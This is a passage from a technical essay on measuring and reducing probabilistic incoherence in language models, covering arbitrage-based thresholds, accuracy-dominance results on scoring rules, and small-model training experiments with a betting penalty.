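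This procedure can leave a contradiction even by its own rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. If the system averages each answer with the next, the first becomes 0.55 and the second 0.65. They still differ by 0.10 because the system averaged each with a different answer. More computation removes contradictions only if the system considers the conflicting answers together and settles on one.

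### Does training help, and is there a trend?

Training may have contributed to Jev's lower incoherence, since its developer says it used reinforcement learning to make the model's decisions well calibrated. But Jev and Qwen3.8-27B come from different companies and may differ in size, design and training data, so Li and colleagues don't attribute Jev's results to any particular cause. Isolating the effect of training would require testing the same model before and after it. A developer who trained only for coherence would also have to check that the answers remained useful, because a model could satisfy every rule in this test by giving each label a probability of one third and its negation two thirds, regardless of the item.

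The experiments on irrelevant notes are consistent with Dragonevskiy's proof that learning to predict text can make a model's probabilities depend on style. They don't test that result, because the proof covers models trained only to predict text, and these models had been trained further. The notes also added content, so style wasn't the only thing that changed.

None of these studies follows a model through training. Andrews and Sarkar put the same questions to three successive models from one developer, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and each answered every question only once. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models from different developers or of different sizes. Such comparisons can show that stronger models are more coherent, but not that incoherence falls over time. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Haiku 5.5,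 but they belong to the same generation. If developers released more small, cheap models every year, the incoherence a typical user meets could rise even while the best models improved.

Combining results from different years doesn't solve this. In 2024, o1-mini broke the negation rule in more than half of its tests on forecasts about world events. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. The two studies used different questions and scored the answers differently, so the gap between their results isn't good evidence of rapid improvement.

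A proper test would give the same set of linked questions to copies of a model saved at several points in its training, or to a long series of successive models from one developer. It would also have to keep the wording, the reasoning settings and the method of reading probabilities fixed. A remark about someone's mood changed GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold, so a small change in the prompt from one year's test to the next could easily hide a real improvement or create a false one.

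## Replacing the limit with a finite threshold

Giving successive models the same questions would show whether incoherence is falling, but not how low it needs to be. The logical induction criterion can't provide that threshold, because it allows any prices for a finite time. Dragonevskiy proposes replacing it with a test of a model's current answers. A researcher picks a small number ε and a bounded trader class, which is a restricted set of betting strategies. The model passes if no strategy in the class guarantees a profit of more than ε per unit staked.

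### A ladder of bettors

In the lowest class, each bet involves two claims, such as a claim and its negation or two wordings of the same claim. In the next class, a bet can involve three, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". Higher classes allow longer chains of inference. In every class, a bet counts only if a rule of inference on the researcher's list connects its claims.

Let Incₖ be the largest arbitrage profit from any such group of at most k claims, and let Inc be the largest from all the claims together. A bettor who may use more claims can't do worse, so

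Inc₂ ≤ Inc₃ ≤ … ≤ Inc.

Like the arbitrage profit for a full list, Incₖ is a distance. It is the largest gap between any one group's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones.

The traveller who gave probabilities of 0.7 to rain, 0.6 to a late train and 0.2 to both passes every test that uses only two of these claims, because any two of the probabilities are coherent together. A bettor can guarantee a profit only by betting on all three.

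A pass on a low rung can mean very little. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win a dollar, and a model gives each ticket a 50% chance. Any two of these probabilities are coherent, since they would be right if one of those two tickets were sure to win. But a bettor who sells equal amounts of more tickets makes a sure profit:

| Most tickets allowed in one bet | Guaranteed profit per unit staked |
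|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.49 |

A computer can check the lower rungs quickly. Among 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, and each group needs only a small linear programme. For any fixed k, the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of claims. No polynomial-time algorithm can check all the claims together unless P = NP.

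Dragonevskiy doesn't claim the mathematics of the ladder as new, since researchers in optimisation already used such local checks. The new contributions are the link to bettors and the proposal to call a model's rung and its ε a degree of "understanding". That word is too strong because, as Dragonevskiy admits, logical bets cannot exploit someone who coherently believes in a flat Earth.

### What survives from logical induction

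The threshold keeps the idea of judging a limited reasoner by what limited bettors can do to it. But logical induction restricts a trader's computing time, while the ladder restricts how many claims one bet can combine. A very simple program can sell all 100 lottery tickets, so a reasoner can pass a test on pairs while making a mistake that is easy to find.

Unlike the limit criterion, the finite threshold does not test learning over time. A bettor faces one set of answers and cannot buy today and sell tomorrow, so a model whose probability for an undecidable sentence swings between 40% and 60% forever can pass every day. The threshold also uses no deductive process. Researchers know how the claims are related because they build the questions from templates.

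Replacing the limit with a finite threshold also drops patterns that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a model gives a 91% chance that each distant digit of pi is a 7 and a 1% chance to each of the other nine values. These probabilities add up to 1, so the model passes on every rung, however many digits turn out not to be 7. A logical inductor could not keep making this mistake, because a fast trader could profit by betting against the 7s as the digits became known.

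The advantage of a finite threshold is that a finite record of answers is enough to check whether a model meets it, which is never true of the logical induction criterion. A few thousand answers can show whether a model passes a test on pairs with ε = 0.01.

### Measuring degrees of incoherence

Setting a threshold assumes that a little incoherence is better than a lot. Staffel (2015) explains in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* that the standard theory only distinguishes people who obey the probability axioms perfectly from people who don't. Since no human obeys them perfectly, the theory puts a careful forecaster in the same category as a confused one.

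Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed dividing an incoherent person's sure loss by the amount invested in the bets. The result depends on whose investment we count. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. A bettor sells this person a one-dollar ticket on each for $1.20 in total, pays out a dollar, and keeps 20 cents. Dividing by the buyer's $1.20 gives a rate of loss of about 0.17. The bettor could have lost at most 40 cents on each ticket, and dividing by that 80 cents gives 0.25. Dividing by the number of tickets, as the arbitrage profit does, gives 0.10.

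Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, considered several such divisors, including one from a neutral viewpoint. The choice of divisor can change which of two people looks more coherent, so an ε has no meaning until we say what the profit is divided by. For example, someone who gives a probability of 0.42 to each of three alternatives, exactly one of which is true, loses 26 cents on three tickets. That is about 8.7 cents per ticket, which makes them look more coherent than the person above. But it is also about 21% of the $1.26 they put at risk, which makes them look less coherent by that measure.

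Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane later suggested using these rates for uncertainty about mathematics, in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). They started from the statistician Leonard Savage's challenge to represent uncertainty so that someone can learn merely by thinking or computing. If the rate counts all of arithmetic as logic, the only coherent probability for a claim about a digit of pi is 0 or 1, so the degree of incoherence is just the size of the error. When the digit is a 7, giving that claim a sensible 10% is then further from coherence than giving it 50%. A bounded trader class avoids this problem by counting only rules that the researcher has listed.

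### Why repairing incoherence improves accuracy

One argument for reducing incoherence doesn't depend on bets. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any incoherent list of probabilities, some coherent list is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. A list that is already coherent can't be improved in this way.

Take the person who gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Whichever is true, the total squared error is

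0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.

Replacing both numbers with 0.5 gives

0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

The prices for the program with three outputs improved in the same way when we made them add up to 1.

For squared error, the proof is geometric. We can plot a list of n probabilities as a point in n dimensions. The coherent lists form a solid region with flat sides, and its corners are the consistent worlds. Let q be an incoherent list, p the nearest coherent list, and w any consistent world. The lines from p to q and from p to w meet at a right angle or a wider one, so by Pythagoras's theorem

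(distance from q to w)² ≥ (distance from p to w)² + (distance from q to p)².

A list's total squared error in a world is its squared distance from that world. The repair therefore lowers the error by at least the squared distance from q to p, which in the example is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Predd and colleagues also give an example with nested events. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.95 to a bill passing by June and 0.55 to its passing by December. The nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both. Switching to it reduces the total squared error by 0.08 if the bill passes by June or has not passed by December, and by 0.48 if it passes between those dates.

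The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6 expects an error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47. It also doesn't reward repairing beliefs of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation to 0.5 and 0.5, since the total absolute error is 1 either way. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced the continuity requirement with the weakest condition that still gives the result.

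A limited reasoner may be unable to complete a repair, but in 2017 Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that a partial repair also helps under suitable scoring rules. If the person above moves to 0.55 and 0.55, their squared error is 0.505 whichever claim is true. Staffel developed the argument in her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022), she shows there that some small step toward coherence always improves accuracy and reduces the sure loss. Dragonevskiy adds that a repair can stop at any rung of the ladder. For example, moving to the nearest list that satisfies all the rules on pairs lowers the total squared error in every world, even if contradictions among three claims remain.

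### Objections to counting less as better

A step toward coherence can make a particular belief less accurate. In the example, the probability of whichever claim is true falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so its squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total error improves only because the error on the false claim falls from 0.36 to 0.25. This is a serious objection for someone who cares about only one of the beliefs. A doctor who uses only the probability that a patient has a disease gains nothing from a more accurate probability that the patient doesn't have it.

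A reasoner can be less incoherent than another and still be less accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation, and another gives 0.5 to both. Only the second is coherent, but if the claim is true, the first has a squared error of 0.05 and the second 0.50. The theorem only compares a list of probabilities with its own repairs, so it gives no general reason to prefer a model with an arbitrage profit of 0.01 to a different model with a profit of 0.05.

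In one sense, the degree of incoherence still measures a fault. For squared error, the squared distance to the nearest coherent list is the largest improvement that any replacement could guarantee. The forecaster who said 0.9 and 0.2 would be sure to reduce the error by 0.005 by switching to 0.85 and 0.15, while the one who said 0.5 to both has no sure improvement to make. The mathematics doesn't settle whether missing a small sure improvement makes someone a worse reasoner than someone who misses none.

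Konek objects to using sure loss to measure how useful someone's probabilities are. Probabilities are useful for choosing good actions, and being open to a Dutch book shows that they are less useful than they could be. But the size of the possible loss is a poor measure of how useful they are. Konek would use a proper scoring rule instead, and shows that some step toward coherence still improves both accuracy and usefulness if the scoring rules for the two are similar enough.

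*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises another problem, which is that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent reasoner more or less coherent depending on what evidence turns up. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to a claim, 0.6 to its negation and 0.4 to seeing a piece of evidence. They think the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. If the evidence appears, Bayes' theorem gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 for the claim and 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.375 for its negation, so the total falls from 1.2 to 1.125. If the evidence doesn't appear, the two probabilities become 0.5 and 0.75, and the total rises to 1.25. A model near its threshold could therefore pass or fail depending on which evidence it happened to receive.

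### Training a model to pass

Dragonevskiy ran five experiments on small open-weight models to see whether training could bring them below a threshold. The first only measured existing models, which were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and SmolLM3-3B. Dragonevskiy planned to abandon the project if every model's median arbitrage profit was below 0.05. All four medians were below 0.05, ranging from 0.000 to 0.024.

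The medians did not show large contradictions between formats. For the smallest model, asking the same question as yes-or-no in Russian and as true-or-false in English allowed a mean sure profit of 0.15, so the two answers differed by about 30 percentage points. The mean was 0.02 at 3 billion parameters and 0.06 at 7 billion. The largest model's median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a possible 0.5 for a pair, on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, but close to zero on capital cities. Dragonevskiy found this pattern only after the planned test had failed, then set new criteria before each later experiment.

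Reading the probabilities was also error-prone. In one format, a Cyrillic answer letter matched the first piece of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the model's apparent answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole run. The betting test exposed this error, which the ordinary quality check had missed.

The second experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on facts while penalising it for the profit a bettor could make from pairs of its answers. On claims it had not seen in training, the median profit from negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, about a hundredth of the level in models trained on the facts alone. But in two of the four runs, accuracy on a reasoning test fell to chance. The model can remove the penalty by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme answers that are consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Dragonevskiy found both kinds of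 collapse.

The third experiment added a calibration term, which penalised squared error on claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now avoided collapse, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, against 83.2% for training on facts alone. A later experiment removed the betting penalty to see how much the calibration term did by itself:

| Version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Profit from negation (median) | Profit between formats (mean) |
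|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Trained on facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration term and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term accounts for part of the improvement on negation but none of the improvement between formats. That fits the two-author theorem, because only the betting penalty compares contexts.

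According to Dragonevskiy's theory, training on pairs should improve other bets on pairs but not bets on three claims. The results only partly support this. In the second experiment, contradictions involving "A and B" changed by no more than noise. But in all ten runs of the third experiment, the model became more consistent about chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C", although the penalty never covered them. The average profit on these chains fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while training on facts alone raised it to 0.020.

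In the fourth experiment, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets among four genuine pairs and four decoys whose claimed logical connection was false. It wasn't told which were which, but it learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine pairs. The model it trained was about as coherent as before. The ability to find genuine pairs matters because real conversations don't come with a list of related claims, though choosing among eight prepared pairs is much simpler than searching ordinary text.

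Results at 7 billion parameters were less stable. The profit from negation fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed, with 51% accuracy on facts. Two other settings, each run twice, avoided collapse.

The fifth experiment showed why a threshold on arbitrage profit needs a separate test of accuracy. It scored the confidence of each answer from 0 for a probability of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, so part of its low incoherence within a format came from extreme confidence. The model resembled the reasoner that picks one possible world at random. SmolLM3-3B was confident about real places and unsure about invented ones, as it should be.

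### Replication and rival methods

The only replication so far seems to be Dragonevskiy's own, on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The mean profit from negation fell from 0.221 to 0.076, and the profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061. With a phrase for "not" that never appeared in training, the median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for models trained without the penalty. The training therefore did more than teach a response to one phrase. But the models are small, most of the test questions share templates with the training questions, and the success criteria, though written in advance, were never registered externally.

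A developer could also repair a model's answers without training it. When Dragonevskiy moved the untrained model's probabilities to nearby coherent ones, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of wordings. The fall doesn't contradict the repair theorem, because accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Averaging them to 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, but both answers are now wrong, whereas one was right before.

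Other methods reward a model for being consistent with itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to bring a model's explanations into line with its behaviour. It can change the explanations, the behaviour, or both in any proportion. A model could achieve this and still have incoherent probabilities, such as probabilities for a claim and its negation that add up to 1.2.

Rewarding agreement can cause collapse in other fields too. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that answer visual questions by generating video, warns that rewarding consistency directly can produce answers that agree but are wrong. For example, a model asked to mark an object in a picture may learn to always mark nothing. The paper's remedy is to compute a consensus answer for each input beforehand and keep it fixed, so that the model can't earn the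 reward by changing its answers together. Dragonevskiy's calibration term uses known facts for a similar purpose.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their linear programme as a training reward for a whole set of related questions. It would give an exact score and wouldn't need a second model to judge the answers. They haven't tested this, and the reward would also need something to tie the answers to the truth.

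### When approximate coherence is enough

Some uses of probabilities can tolerate a fair amount of incoherence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied which of a model's beliefs are fragile. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. To measure a belief's stability, they consider the other claims the model doesn't reject, and calculate the fraction that leave the belief above a threshold when the model takes them as given.

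They estimated these probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models, using separate classifiers trained to recognise true, false and meaningless statements. At most 0.21% of the pairs of claims they tested were exactly coherent. But the median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was small, at 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

Dies and colleagues consider this close enough to use probability theory as a reference for studying the models. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, beliefs with lower stability scores shifted more on average when a user repeatedly challenged them than higher-scoring beliefs that the model held equally strongly. The evidence for each combination is weaker, since only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero.

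Approximate coherence is enough here because the study compares beliefs with one another and doesn't act on any single number. The distance is an average over nine probabilities, so a value of 0.052 could come from one probability that is off by almost 0.16. Stability also depends on whether a probability is above or below a cutoff, and a tiny adjustment can move it across. Dies and colleagues therefore warn that a small distance doesn't show that the stability scores would stay the same if the probabilities were made coherent.

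### What should set ε

A suitable ε depends on the use. For a decision that rests on one probability, we can work out how much incoherence could cost. Suppose acting on a claim gains G dollars if it is true and loses L dollars if it is false. At probability q, the expected gain is

q·G − (1 − q)·L = q·(G + L) − L.

If the arbitrage profit is ε, we can make the model's answers coherent by changing each by at most ε, which changes the expected gain by at most ε·(G + L). With ε = 0.01, that is 30 cents when G + L is $30 and $300,000 when it is $30 million, so ε should be smaller when the stakes are higher. This bound covers only the loss from incoherence, and a coherent model that is badly wrong about q can cause much larger losses.

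Whether users can choose the wording matters as much. If a hospital always asks a model about a disease through the same form, a gap between wordings that nobody uses does no harm. But if loan applicants can rephrase their descriptions until the model rates them above a cutoff, the largest gap matters more than the average. At 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy's mean profit between formats was only 0.064, but about 13% of the claims allowed a profit above 0.25. Potash found that persistent gaps were specific to particular items, so subtracting a single correction from every answer wouldn't remove them. Where users control the wording, the threshold should apply to the worst cases, and the test should include wordings users have a reason to try.

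Small errors can also add up along a chain of inference. Suppose each step combines the previous conclusion with one new premise. If the model starts from a claim at 0.99 and every new premise is also at 0.99, coherence requires the conclusion after ten steps to have a probability of at least 0.89. Now suppose the model passes a test on three claims with ε = 0.01. A bet on one step uses three tickets, so the model may fall short by 0.03 at each step. Dragonevskiy's bound on chains then guarantees only

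1 − [0.01 + 10·(0.01 + 0.03)] = 0.59.

To keep the shortfall from incoherence below five percentage points over ten steps, ε would have to be less than about 0.0017.

The preprint also presents the ladder as a protection against overconfident conclusions, but rules of inference usually set only a minimum probability for a conclusion. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, a conclusion that follows from them must have a probability of at least 0.8. A probability of 0.99 may also be coherent, because the conclusion could be true for other reasons. A bettor can punish an excessive probability only when some other rule sets a maximum.

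Finally, ε should be smaller if someone can repeat the same bet. GPT-OSS-120B's mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021 in the stock market study is about a fifth of a cent on a one-dollar stake, which hardly matters for a single bet. Over a million bets it comes to about $2,100, and a bettor who could choose the stocks would make more by skipping those with little profit. If a system with fixed answers can afford to lose $1,000 over a million one-dollar bets, ε can be at most 0.001. If a system records its losses and corrects the answers that caused them, ε can be larger, because a bettor can exploit each contradiction only a few times.
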